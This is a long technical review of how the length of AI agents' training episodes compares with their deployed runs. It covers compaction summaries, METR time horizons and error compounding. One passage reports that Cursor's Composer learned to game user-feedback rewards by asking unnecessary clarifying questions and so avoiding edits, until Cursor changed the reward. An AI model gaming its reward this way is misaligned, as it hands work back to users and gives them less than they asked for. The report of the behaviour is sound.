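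Large developers also train across joins. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) calls the model the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction, and mentions internal runs of more than 24 hours. OpenAI did not say how many windows a training episode contained or how it rewarded the summaries. Its description would fit episodes of anywhere from two windows to fifty, so the 24-hour runs may have had far more joins than any training episode.

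Cursor trains Composer on episodes that chain together several stretches of work with summaries. Cassano and Rush compared the trained summaries with those from a carefully written prompt thousands of tokens long. The trained summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, while the prompted ones averaged more than 5,000. On Cursor's internal benchmark, the trained summaries also halved the errors caused by compaction, whether the model summarized at 40,000 tokens or at 80,000.

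A later example is Li and colleagues' method, which was used in training GLM-5.2. In their published experiments, an episode could include up to three compactions, and so up to four windows of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens each. Jiang and colleagues also allow up to three compactions. According to *SuffiCE* (2026), methods that train acting and summarizing together are still immature because they are hard to get started and generalize poorly.

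### How the final reward reaches a summary

Cursor uses the simplest rule, which is to apply the final reward to every token the model wrote in the chain, including the summaries. In simplified form, the update is

Σₛ Σᵢ A × ∇ log π(yₛ,ᵢ | xₛ,ᵢ)

Here yₛ,ᵢ is token i of segment s, xₛ,ᵢ is the text in the model's context when it wrote that token, π is the probability the model gives the token, and A is the attempt's advantage. When the model writes a summary, x is the old history, and when it resumes work, x begins with that summary. In this formula, the summary and the later work share only A. If the agent fails because the summary left out a file path, the update therefore makes the whole summary and everything else in the attempt less likely, without identifying the omission. These errors in assigning credit cancel only over many attempts.

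Li and colleagues had to correct two distortions. One arises because a summary is much shorter than a stretch of work. If training gives every segment equal weight, a token in a 1,000-token summary counts 20 times as much as a token in a 20,000-token stretch of work. They weighted all tokens equally instead. Without this change, the 106-billion-parameter model's score on software issues fell from 66.4% to 60.0%.

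The other distortion concerns time. Their method gives less credit to tokens written long before the final result. Because it processes each segment separately, a naive calculation would treat the result as if it came right at the end of every segment. They correct this by multiplying each segment's advantages by

(γλ)ᴺ

N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments, and γλ, which is at or slightly below 1, sets how fast credit fades. If γλ were 0.99998, for example, a summary followed by 30,000 more tokens would keep 55% of its credit. Leaving out this correction lowered the score to 63.0%.

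They also trained across joins without rewarding the summaries. The larger model then scored 64.5% on software issues and 21.7% on terminal tasks, compared with 66.4% and 26.2% under the full method. Its summaries got shorter during training, whereas rewarded summaries grew longer and more detailed. Cursor's trained summaries, however, were much shorter than its prompted ones, so length alone is a poor guide to quality.

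Because the final reward is such a noisy signal for summaries, Jiang and colleagues add a direct measure of what the summary changed:

D = Σ KL(π(· | summary, s) ‖ π(· | full history, s))

After a compaction, the agent works from the summary. For each token the agent writes, the training system also calculates the probabilities the same model would have given with the full history in its context. In both cases, s is everything that has happened since the compaction. KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. If the summary omits a failed fix, the model may be likely to retry that fix when working from the summary but not when it has the full history, so D rises. Training rewards summaries with a low D and also moves the agent's later actions toward those it would have taken with the full history.

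With a 4-billion-parameter model and a 32,000-token context, this added 4.6 points on a web research benchmark and 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified over using the final reward alone. The method needs no extra attempts. But D only covers the work up to the next compaction, so a summary isn't penalized for losing a detail that first matters two segments later. *SUMONE* (2026) avoids this by hiding parts of the old history and rewarding a summary according to how well another model can reconstruct them from it. The agent's later work doesn't affect this reward.

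### Fresh sessions compared with one long session

Instead of extending one run, a user can spend the same budget on several independent ones. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, tested this on open-ended tasks where every submission gets a score. They converted the scores into Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts provide a natural yardstick. If one side makes n attempts and the other m, the best of them all is equally likely to be any of the n + m. The odds are therefore n to m, which gives a lead of

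400 × log₁₀(n / m)

Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points. Across 14 problems, four coding agents at first gained more than 400 points from each tenfold increase in tokens, but all four gained less at the largest budgets, of up to 100 million cumulative tokens per session.

On a packing puzzle, Kimi K2.7 fell below the yardstick at 38 million tokens. Liu, Mang and colleagues therefore predicted that 100 million tokens would be best split into three sessions. Their formula rounds down, which should have given two, but three was the best of the six splits they tried. Three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons.

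These sessions ran in parallel and passed nothing to each other, so the result is weak evidence about hand-offs. The better sessions also ran through more than one window. In one of the 100-million-token sessions, only about 3 million tokens were uncached, which is enough new text to fill the model's 256,000-token window about 12 times. At the same ratio, each session in the three-way split would fill it about four times, and each in the ten-way split about once. On this puzzle, it helped both to start fresh and to let each session run through several windows.

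Zhang and colleagues cite this result in *Stateless Language Agents* (October 2026). Every session in their system starts fresh, but the harness carries work over by storing the candidate solutions and their scores. An advisor agent reads a digest of these and assigns experiments to worker agents, which see only their own assignment, code and feedback. In one task, the agents had to make a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible. Three runs averaged 1,112 cycles after a billion tokens, compared with 1,276 for the best rival system, which relies on long-running conversations. The new system matched the rival's final result after 68 million tokens, while the rival needed 986 million. It is unknown how much of this advantage comes from fresh sessions, because the rival also chose its experiments differently and Zhang and colleagues never tested their own system with agents that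 keep their conversations.

Yan and colleagues came closer to such a test. Using GPT-5.5 on the game benchmark, they compared three of their loops with one session that they prompted to continue twice. The loops scored 71.5 and the continued session scored 58.2. But the loops were already 10.1 points ahead after the first pass, before the single session had continued, so later passes can account for only about 3 points of the 13-point gap.

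### When segmentation closes the gap

A long run is a series of familiar episodes if the state carried from one segment to the next contains everything needed for the next decision and resembles the starting states the agent saw in training. The run's total length then doesn't affect how well the agent acts in each episode, but either condition can fail.

Summaries often omit something useful. When Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote an agent's summaries, its success rate on software issues ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, with only about one summary per task. The agent scored 50.5% with its own summaries, so better ones would have added at least five points. Keeping only the code also loses useful information. When Yan and colleagues kept the code but withheld the test evidence from the planner, the score after three loops fell from 71.5 to 65.2. When they kept the evidence but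 made the developer start from an empty folder each time, it fell to 63.7.

Carrying over more information can also do harm. When Zhang and colleagues let workers read the full record of experiments and each other's code, the system needed 5 to 11 more cycles after an extra 100 million tokens. In a full billion-token run, it ended 224 cycles behind. That was a single run, but it suggests short tests can miss problems with the carried state.

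RECAP's measure is based on how closely an agent matches what it would do with its full history, which isn't always the right goal. For example, a nearly full context tended to make Sonnet 4.5 finish early. A summary that perfectly preserved its behavior would preserve that tendency too, which is why Anthropic used resets.

The number of joins between segments in training partly determines how familiar later joins look to the agent. Training with three compactions is enough for a run with fifty if the fiftieth join looks much like the third. Harness-of-Harness makes this more likely because each session starts from the same kinds of documents rather than from a summary of a summary. The code still grows more complicated during the run, and an agent trained only on early joins hasn't practiced working with such complicated code. KLong's imitation stage helps by including pieces from late in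 long runs.

*Reasoning Cache* provides the best evidence that training on short segments can be enough for long runs. Its models trained on short stretches of reasoning, used summaries to continue, and kept improving at about ten times the training length. But they used no tools, so their mistakes could not damage a codebase.

Zhang and colleagues suggest making the match exact by using each worker's short trial, which already ends in a score, as a reinforcement-learning episode, but they have not trained a model this way. A possible drawback is that each trial's score rewards only the immediate result, so an agent would gain nothing by leaving code that later sessions can build on. The final rewards used by Cursor and by Li and colleagues do give credit for work in earlier segments, but only segments within the same episode.

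Small losses also add up over a long run, even if every join looks familiar. If each join preserves everything important 99% of the time and nothing repairs the failures, the chance that everything important survives 70 joins is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. A tester that checks the whole product against the original requirements can catch such losses, as long as those requirements are never summarized.

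## How large the gap is and which way it is moving

Most deployed runs are shorter than a one-hour training episode, but the longest published projects lasted hundreds of hours. For ordinary requests, the gap is probably narrowing, because their length has barely changed while training limits have risen. For the longest deployed runs it may be widening, but that depends on which training runs one compares and how quickly agents are speeding up.

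### The gap in run time

The table divides several deployed lengths by one hour, MACO-RL's time limit for coding and terminal tasks.

| Deployed work | Length | Length gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median stretch in Claude Code | 45 seconds | 1/80 |
| Average translation job in the Bun port | at most 32 minutes | at most 0.53 |
| 99.9th percentile stretch in Claude Code, January 2026 | 45 minutes | 0.75 |
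| 99.9th percentile stretch, Jellyfish customers | 94 minutes | 1.6 |
| Main session on the Riemann hypothesis | 36 hours | 36 |
| Whole Bun port, or whole Fermat proof | 11 days | 264 |

These ratios compare one group's training with another's deployment. MACO-RL trained a 27-billion-parameter research model, while Claude models did all the deployed work in the table, and Anthropic doesn't publish its training limits. If Anthropic's limit were ten hours, an eleven-day project would be 26 times as long as the limit, and the median stretch would be 1/800 as long. Other published training runs also give smaller ratios. Eleven days is 137 times the average attempt in QwenGyre's longest tasks and 44 times KLong's final six-hour limit.

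Dividing deployment length by the training turn limit also understates the gap for a typical training episode, which ends before reaching the limit. A typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions, which is 27% of MACO-RL's 150-turn limit but 65% of the 62 turns its software episodes averaged late in training.

The size of the gap for a single run can depend on how length is measured. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes, which is 0.65 of MACO-RL's turn limit and 0.37 of its time limit. Only two actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's workspace. The paper argues that these two actions are what matter in the run, and that no single step count can define a long task. It calls a task long-horizon if the outcome depends on keeping track of earlier state, managing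 dependencies or recovering from errors over repeated interactions. That definition can include a 98-action run well within the training limit and may exclude three days of polling a server.

### Why rare long runs matter

Long runs can matter even if only about one stretch in 1,000 gets near the training limit, because each takes up much more of an agent's time than a short one.

Suppose that 0.1% of runs last 1,000 minutes and the rest last one minute. Out of 1,000 runs, the 999 short ones take 999 minutes in total and the long one takes 1,000, so half of all agent time is in the long run. In general, if a share p of runs last L minutes and the others last S minutes, the long runs' share of agent time is

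pL / (pL + (1 − p)S)

If training episodes were limited to one hour, 99.9% of the runs in this example would fit within one. But the long run would continue for 940 minutes past the limit, and those minutes would make up 47% of the agents' total running time.

Real usage is less extreme, at least in interactive sessions. Jellyfish's percentiles (1 minute at the median, 8 at the 95th, 27 at the 99th and 94 at the 99.9th) imply that the longest 1% of stretches took up at least 6% of agent time. Among 1,000 stretches, the longest ten must total at least 9 × 27 + 94 = 337 minutes, and the other 990 can total at most 5,180. The true share could be several times higher, since many of the shorter stretches were probably well below the maximum lengths assumed here. Including scripted runs with nobody present, which these data leave out, would probably raise it further.

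### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in agents' abilities is the growth of METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR (2026) revised its task suite in January and estimated faster growth for recent years.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Growth per year, revised suite |
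| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row of the revised suite still uses old estimates for the oldest models, which METR didn't test again.

The new suite has 228 tasks instead of 170. With the models unchanged, it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lowering the earlier estimates and raising the later one makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the choice of tasks alone can change the doubling time by about a fifth.

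The horizons of the strongest models were also becoming hard to measure. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result is compatible with both a seven-month doubling time, which would have given 6.4 hours, and a 3.6-month one, which would have given 8.1. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

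Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, with much longer tasks, on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), or growing about tenfold a year. This secondhand doubling time falls between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, which suggests that the recent fast growth continued rather than sped up again.

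The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler redid METR's analysis with several treatments of the uncertainty in human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but this hardly affects the growth rate because every model's horizon rises by a similar factor. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short compared with those for easier tasks and bias the estimated doubling time.

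There is less reason to trust the trend for tasks that would take people a week or more. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but the available tasks in their analysis took people at most 30 hours. For longer tasks, difficulty for AI could rise faster or slower with human time than it does for shorter ones. In addition, Faisal writes that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates.

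### How fast training limits are growing

Training limits have no comparable data series. In February 2025, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained with 40 turns on tasks that took up to 32K tokens. In November 2026, MACO-RL's highest limits were 150 turns and 128K tokens. Turns grew 3.75-fold in 21 months, a doubling time of 11 months, and tokens grew fourfold, a doubling time of 10.5 months.

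This trend is based on only two data points in each unit, both from research on fairly small models, and the 32K figure describes the tasks rather than a training limit. Other pairs of training runs show very different trends.

| Earlier training run | Later training run | Months between | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 turns, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 150 turns, MACO-RL | 21 | 11 months |
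| 32K tokens, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 128K tokens, MACO-RL | 21 | 10.5 months |
| 20 minutes, Together AI | 60 minutes, MACO-RL | 16 | 10 months |
| 131K tokens, Golubev and colleagues | 128K tokens, MACO-RL | 15 | no growth |
| 20 minutes, Together AI | 1.93 hours on average, QwenGyre | 14 | 5.5 months |
| 32K tokens, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 1 million tokens, Kimi K3 | 17 | 3.4 months |

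Training lengths at large developers may therefore be growing about as fast as METR's time horizon, while limits in academic work grow much more slowly or not at all. Large developers' training matters more for this comparison because their models do most of the long tasks in deployment, but only the last two rows include any of that training.

Limits also depend on the task. *Elastic Horizon*, published in September 2026, trained agents on AppWorld's simulated phone apps with a limit of 50 turns. That is only ten more than Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues allowed on AppWorld 19 months earlier, presumably because its tasks, such as paying back a friend, take no more steps than they did then. Much of the apparent growth in training limits may come from researchers moving to longer tasks, not from longer episodes on the same ones.

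### Combining the two trends

If deployment length doubles every dD months and training length every dT months, the length gap after t months is

G(t) = G₀ × 2^(t/dD − t/dT)

G₀ is the gap at the start. The gap doubles every dD × dT / (dT − dD) months if dD is smaller than dT, and shrinks if dD is larger.

The gap's trend differs between typical and extreme runs. The median Claude Code stretch hardly changed over several months, so its doubling time is very long. If training limits double every ten months and the median stays at 45 seconds, its gap falls from 1/80 to 1/160 in ten months. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. With the same training trend, its gap would double every five and a half months. However, this estimate extrapolates from a single three-month period, and the percentile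 fell somewhat afterward.

METR's series is longer, so it is tempting to use its 3.6 months as dD. But the time horizon is measured in human working time, and training limits are in the agent's own run time, turns or tokens. An agent that works s times as fast as a person needs a run time of

D = H / s

for a task that takes a person H hours. If H doubles every dH months and s every dS months, run time grows more slowly than the horizon:

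1/dD = 1/dH − 1/dS

Suppose that people always give agents the longest tasks the agents can do, that the horizon doubles every four months, and that training limits double every ten months. At the start, the agent takes 45 minutes to do a task that takes a person five hours, and the training limit is one hour. The agent's speed relative to a person doubles every 12 months in the first case and every five months in the second. The agent's speeds are invented.

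| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human time for the task | 5 hours | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| Training limit | 1 hour | 2.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Run time, speed doubles every 12 months | 45 minutes | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| Length gap | 0.75 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Run time, speed doubles every 5 months | 45 minutes | 68 minutes | 103 minutes |
| Length gap | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

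The time horizon grows 64-fold in both cases, but the gap triples in the first and shrinks by more than half in the second. Determining whether the gap is growing or shrinking therefore requires a matching series of agents' run times in addition to METR's trend, and METR doesn't publish one.

Generating text faster shortens a run, but so do running subagents in parallel and making fewer mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into 80. A better model could finish the same task in a quarter of the steps. Faster hardware can narrow the gap measured in minutes without changing the gap measured in turns. But it also speeds up training, which lets more turns fit into a one-hour episode.

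### What could hold training length back

Better scheduling and partial rollouts make long episodes more efficient to run, but the gains have been about twofold, while deployed projects can be hundreds of times longer than a training episode. Longer episodes can also harm training, even when compute is not a constraint. In *Elastic Horizon*, agents trained with a fixed limit of 50 turns benefited from the longer episodes on AppWorld, where many tasks involve several apps. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, the same limit hurt results and made training unstable. *Elastic Horizon* concludes that each setting has an effective length, beyond which extra turns make learning less efficient. Its method, which varies the limit, did best on both benchmarks with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. It also used 25% fewer tokens per step than ordinary GRPO in the middle of training.

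Some tasks take too long to judge for complete episodes to be useful in training. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review pointed out that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is slow to confirm, and gave choosing a new research direction as an example. Users can already give such tasks to agents, even if the result takes months to judge. The gap could become largest for this kind of work, because people can deploy agents on it well before anyone can train them on complete attempts.

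### Training in the product's own harness

Developers can also narrow the gap by training agents in the software that users run. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) observes that coding agents usually train in a simple loop without the compaction, session memory or subagents of a commercial product. It trains inside a production coding agent instead. Wang and colleagues, who train inside Claude Code, argue that rebuilding a commercial harness for training would be impractical because such products change quickly. They add that the model would then train in a different setting from the one it later works in.

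Training in the deployment harness, such as Claude Code, doesn't make episodes longer by itself. But with the product's compaction in place, the developer can extend episodes as far as time and money allow, and the agent trains on the same transitions between segments that it encounters in deployment.

### Learning from real use

A developer could remove the gap for some runs by training on deployment itself. Cursor does this for its coding model Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

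1. Users work with the current version of the model.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns users' responses into rewards.
3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results are good.

Cursor trains on real use mainly for realism, because users are much harder to simulate than computers. The training data therefore also have the same lengths as the product's actual runs. In a comparison run on real users, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

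However, most of those runs are short. Users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so the data contain few examples of day-long work. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, returning to the user only every few hours or less. They think user feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This feedback will also fit poorly into the five-hour cycle, which is short partly so that Cursor can train each version on data from that same version. A 24-hour run would outlast four releases, so Cursor would have to update less often or accept older data, the same tradeoff as in asynchronous training.

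Deployment also provides less information per task than a training environment. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which each task arrives once, the agent makes one live attempt, and the user gives feedback once. GRPO works by comparing several attempts at the same task, so the developer would need a critic instead. The agent can also learn without changing its weights, by saving memories or skills in the harness.

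With one response per run, long runs contribute very little of the feedback. In the example where 0.1% of runs take up half of all agent time, those runs would produce only one in 1,000 responses. A developer could give them more weight in training, but the outcome would then depend on a few responses, and user feedback is already so noisy that Cursor needs large batches.

Rewards from users can also shorten runs by accident. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, so it changed the reward. Each unnecessary question returns the work to the user early, so a model trained this way could work for shorter stretches even as its abilities improve.

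### Whether real work follows METR's trend

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check success on most of them, so agents may do worse on the work people actually give them. For delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October. Results also depended heavily on the kind of work. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

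A success rate of 46% implies a 50% horizon of roughly two to three hours for this work. The reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new tasks is a working week, which is 13 to 20 times as long.

The gap is larger in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Naam, an author and investor, used internal data that OpenAI and Google had published. According to Faisal, the 80% horizon on real work was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times higher for Google's model and 33 times higher for OpenAI's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, was more than 110 times higher for both. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend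 predicts.

Naam estimated the horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR did not measure them directly. Any error in the conversion carries over into the ratios. Naam also compares the companies' real-work horizons with an estimated frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which gives ratios of 133 and 177. These are about four times the ratios for matching models, so much of the larger gap comes from comparing different models.

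Naam lists three objections, including that the index may be weak and that Anthropic may be far ahead. Such a lead could explain why OpenAI and Google trail a frontier that includes Anthropic's models, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's model with an estimate for the same model.

The remaining objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, which would greatly affect the 80% horizon. If 10% of tasks can't be done by anyone, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Given the slope of METR's success curves, that alone would make the measured 80% horizon 2.2 times shorter. If 15% were impossible, it would be five times shorter, and at 20% or more there might be no task length at which the agent reached 80%. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks, which may partly explain why the two horizons differ.

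Human time may also mean different things in the two sets of data. METR's horizons are based on skilled people who are new to the project, while a researcher's two-hour task probably takes two hours for someone who knows the code. If outsiders at OpenAI took 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's code fixes, tasks of two to four hours would take them 10 to 72 hours, a range that includes METR's working week. This estimate is based on a few tasks, but it shows that a difference in familiarity could explain much of the ratio.

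METR's results support the weaker claim that real work is harder than its original benchmark. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Even so, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, came out as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

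The growth rate of real-work horizons matters more for the length gap than their level. If they were always 33 times shorter than METR's, G₀ would be smaller but dD would stay the same, so the gap would widen or narrow at the same rate. Impossible tasks and unfamiliar code also mainly affect the level, as long as their influence stays constant. Only slower growth in real-work horizons, which Naam claims is happening, would change the direction.

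OpenAI's figures, by contrast, suggest growth close to METR's trend. With METR's slope, a rise from 23% to 46% implies that the 50% horizon grew 3.4-fold in seven months, doubling about every four months. This comparison covers a longer period than Naam's, but it rests on two estimates. Researchers probably also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress in both comparisons.

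## How performance changes beyond the trained length

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but most studies that show this don't establish whether the length of training episodes contributes. Longer tasks are usually harder, and a long run gives an agent more chances to make a mistake even if training covered runs of that length. In the few experiments that change the episode length in training and keep the test the same, training on shorter episodes sometimes gave about the same results and sometimes clearly worse ones. None of these experiments shows performance dropping suddenly at the training limit.

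### Compounding errors

The simplest model treats a run as a chain of steps that all have to go right. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a run of H steps succeeds with probability

P(H) = rᴴ

An agent with a per-step success rate of r = 0.99 completes about 37% of 100-step runs but only 0.004% of 1,000-step runs. Its completion rate falls to 50% at 69 steps. Cutting its error rate tenfold, to 0.1% per step, raises that length to 693 steps.

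In this model, step 1,000 is as reliable as step 10, and the success rate declines smoothly as tasks get longer, regardless of the length of the training episodes.

Real agents differ from the model partly because they repair many of their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but later fixes 90% of those mistakes. Then 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and 37% of 1,000-step runs succeed. If it fixes 99% of its mistakes, 90% of those runs succeed.

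Second, errors cluster in certain runs, such as those where the agent has misunderstood the task, while other runs may have none. Suppose 90% of runs contain no errors and the other 10% average one error every ten steps. The overall error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of runs succeed whether they last 100 steps or 1,000. For a given average error rate, clustering makes long runs more likely to succeed, because most of the errors occur in runs that have already failed.

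METR's curves of success rate against task length are much flatter than a constant error rate would produce. With a constant error rate, an agent that succeeds on half of the tasks at its time horizon would succeed on 25% of tasks twice as long and 0.1% of tasks ten times as long. The slope of METR's curves gives 36% and 12%. Differences between tasks probably explain much of this gap, since some long tasks are easy for an agent and some short ones are impossible.

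If the error rate rises during a run, success falls faster than rᴴ. Poor performance beyond the trained length would cause this, but so would a crowded context or damage from earlier mistakes.

### Three reasons for a lower success rate

Suppose an agent trained on episodes of up to 100 turns completes 95% of 20-turn bug fixes, but only 30% of 300-turn projects that consist of 15 such pieces. There are three possible reasons:

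- the pieces of the project are harder than ordinary bug fixes;
- the project has more pieces, and all of them have to go right;
- the agent works less well after turn 100 because training never covered that part of a run.

If an agent completes each piece of a task 95% of the time, length alone would reduce its success rate on a 15-piece task to 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. To find out why the rate falls further, to 30%, a researcher could give the agent each piece separately, starting from a correct version of all the earlier work. If the agent completes 92.3% of the pieces, slightly harder pieces explain the rest of the drop, because 0.923¹⁵ is 30%. If it still completes 95%, something must be getting worse during the run.

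Even that result wouldn't show that the training limit is responsible. The researcher would also have to train a second version of the agent on longer episodes and give it the same projects. Most published studies vary only the task or the length of the run.

### More steps of the same kind

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, came closest to changing the length of a run without changing its difficulty. The study covers nine models, 10,664 runs and four artificial tasks, with 2 to 32 steps:

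- keeping track of several account balances;
- following one variable through a series of assignments;
- applying a series of edits to a short piece of text;
- following a hidden chain of links, where the agent has to inspect each link to find the next.

The first three tasks give the model its instructions directly, while in the fourth the agent chooses its own tool calls. The table shows success rates on the fourth task for five of the models.

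| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

These are old models, and current agents routinely work for far more than 16 steps, so the shape of the decline is more interesting than its level. A geometric curve like rᴴ fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply.

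For some models in the table, success rates fall faster than they would if the chance of failure were the same at every step. With a constant chance of failure, Qwen2.5-72B's 87% at 8 steps would imply 76% at 16, but it scored 13%. All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts per entry. That is too few to measure the curve precisely, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

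Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Agents didn't necessarily become more error-prone, because a single mistake can lower the accuracy of many later steps. For example, if an agent gets an account balance wrong at step 5, the balance may still be wrong at step 20.

Mittal gave models the same operations in three formats to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. With one instruction per turn and the full history in view, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by 36%. With a shortened history, each doubling cut the odds by 50%. When all the operations came in a single prompt, each doubling cut the odds by 33%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 36% result.

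Mittal concludes that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, causes the decline. The single-prompt result suggests that having many turns is not the problem. The shortened-history result is weaker evidence, because shortening the history also removed information the model could have used.

The study's projections for real work are unreliable. Mittal uses an average r of 0.61 and the geometric formula to project 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100, but 0.61⁸ is about 2% and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. The projections may average the curves of very different models. If half the models had r = 1 and half had r = 0.22, the average would be 0.61 and half of all 100-step runs would succeed. An average r is therefore a poor predictor of success on long runs.

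### Tasks that take people longer

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, used more realistic tasks. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three attempts per task in each of two harnesses, and collected 23,392 completed runs. They sorted the tasks by how long each would take a person. The table shows success rates in the simpler harness.

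| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

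GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks but fell to fourth on the longest, so a ranking based on short tasks would be a poor guide for choosing a model for long ones.

The longest tasks took few steps compared with agent training episodes. The harness stopped runs after 70 steps (50, according to another part of the paper), while MACO-RL's training episodes can have 150 turns. It also stopped runs after 120,000 input tokens. If that total counts earlier text again each time the model rereads it, an agent adding 1,200 tokens per turn would reach the limit on its 14th turn. The harness may therefore have caused some of the decline by cutting off unfinished work.

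The decline also depends on the kind of work. On software tasks, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 for the shortest group to 0.44 for the longest. On document tasks, it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person just as long. This fits the idea that the number of steps matters more than how long a person takes, although the software tasks may also be harder in other ways.

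Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than the geometric rate rᴴ, but their data don't show this overall. They assume that tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours take about four times as many steps as the shortest ones. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, and the actual rate was 22.2%. For eight of the ten models, however, the same calculation predicts a rate that is too low. For DeepSeek V3, it predicts 74%, and the actual rate was 84.8%.

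They also attribute the supposed extra decline to correlated errors, but at a fixed error rate, correlation makes the decline smaller. Part of their evidence is that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. About a third of its runs on the longest tasks failed, so most of those failures came before it had completed the first part, which was usually the easiest. This looks more like difficulty with the task from the beginning than a decline in performance over a long run.

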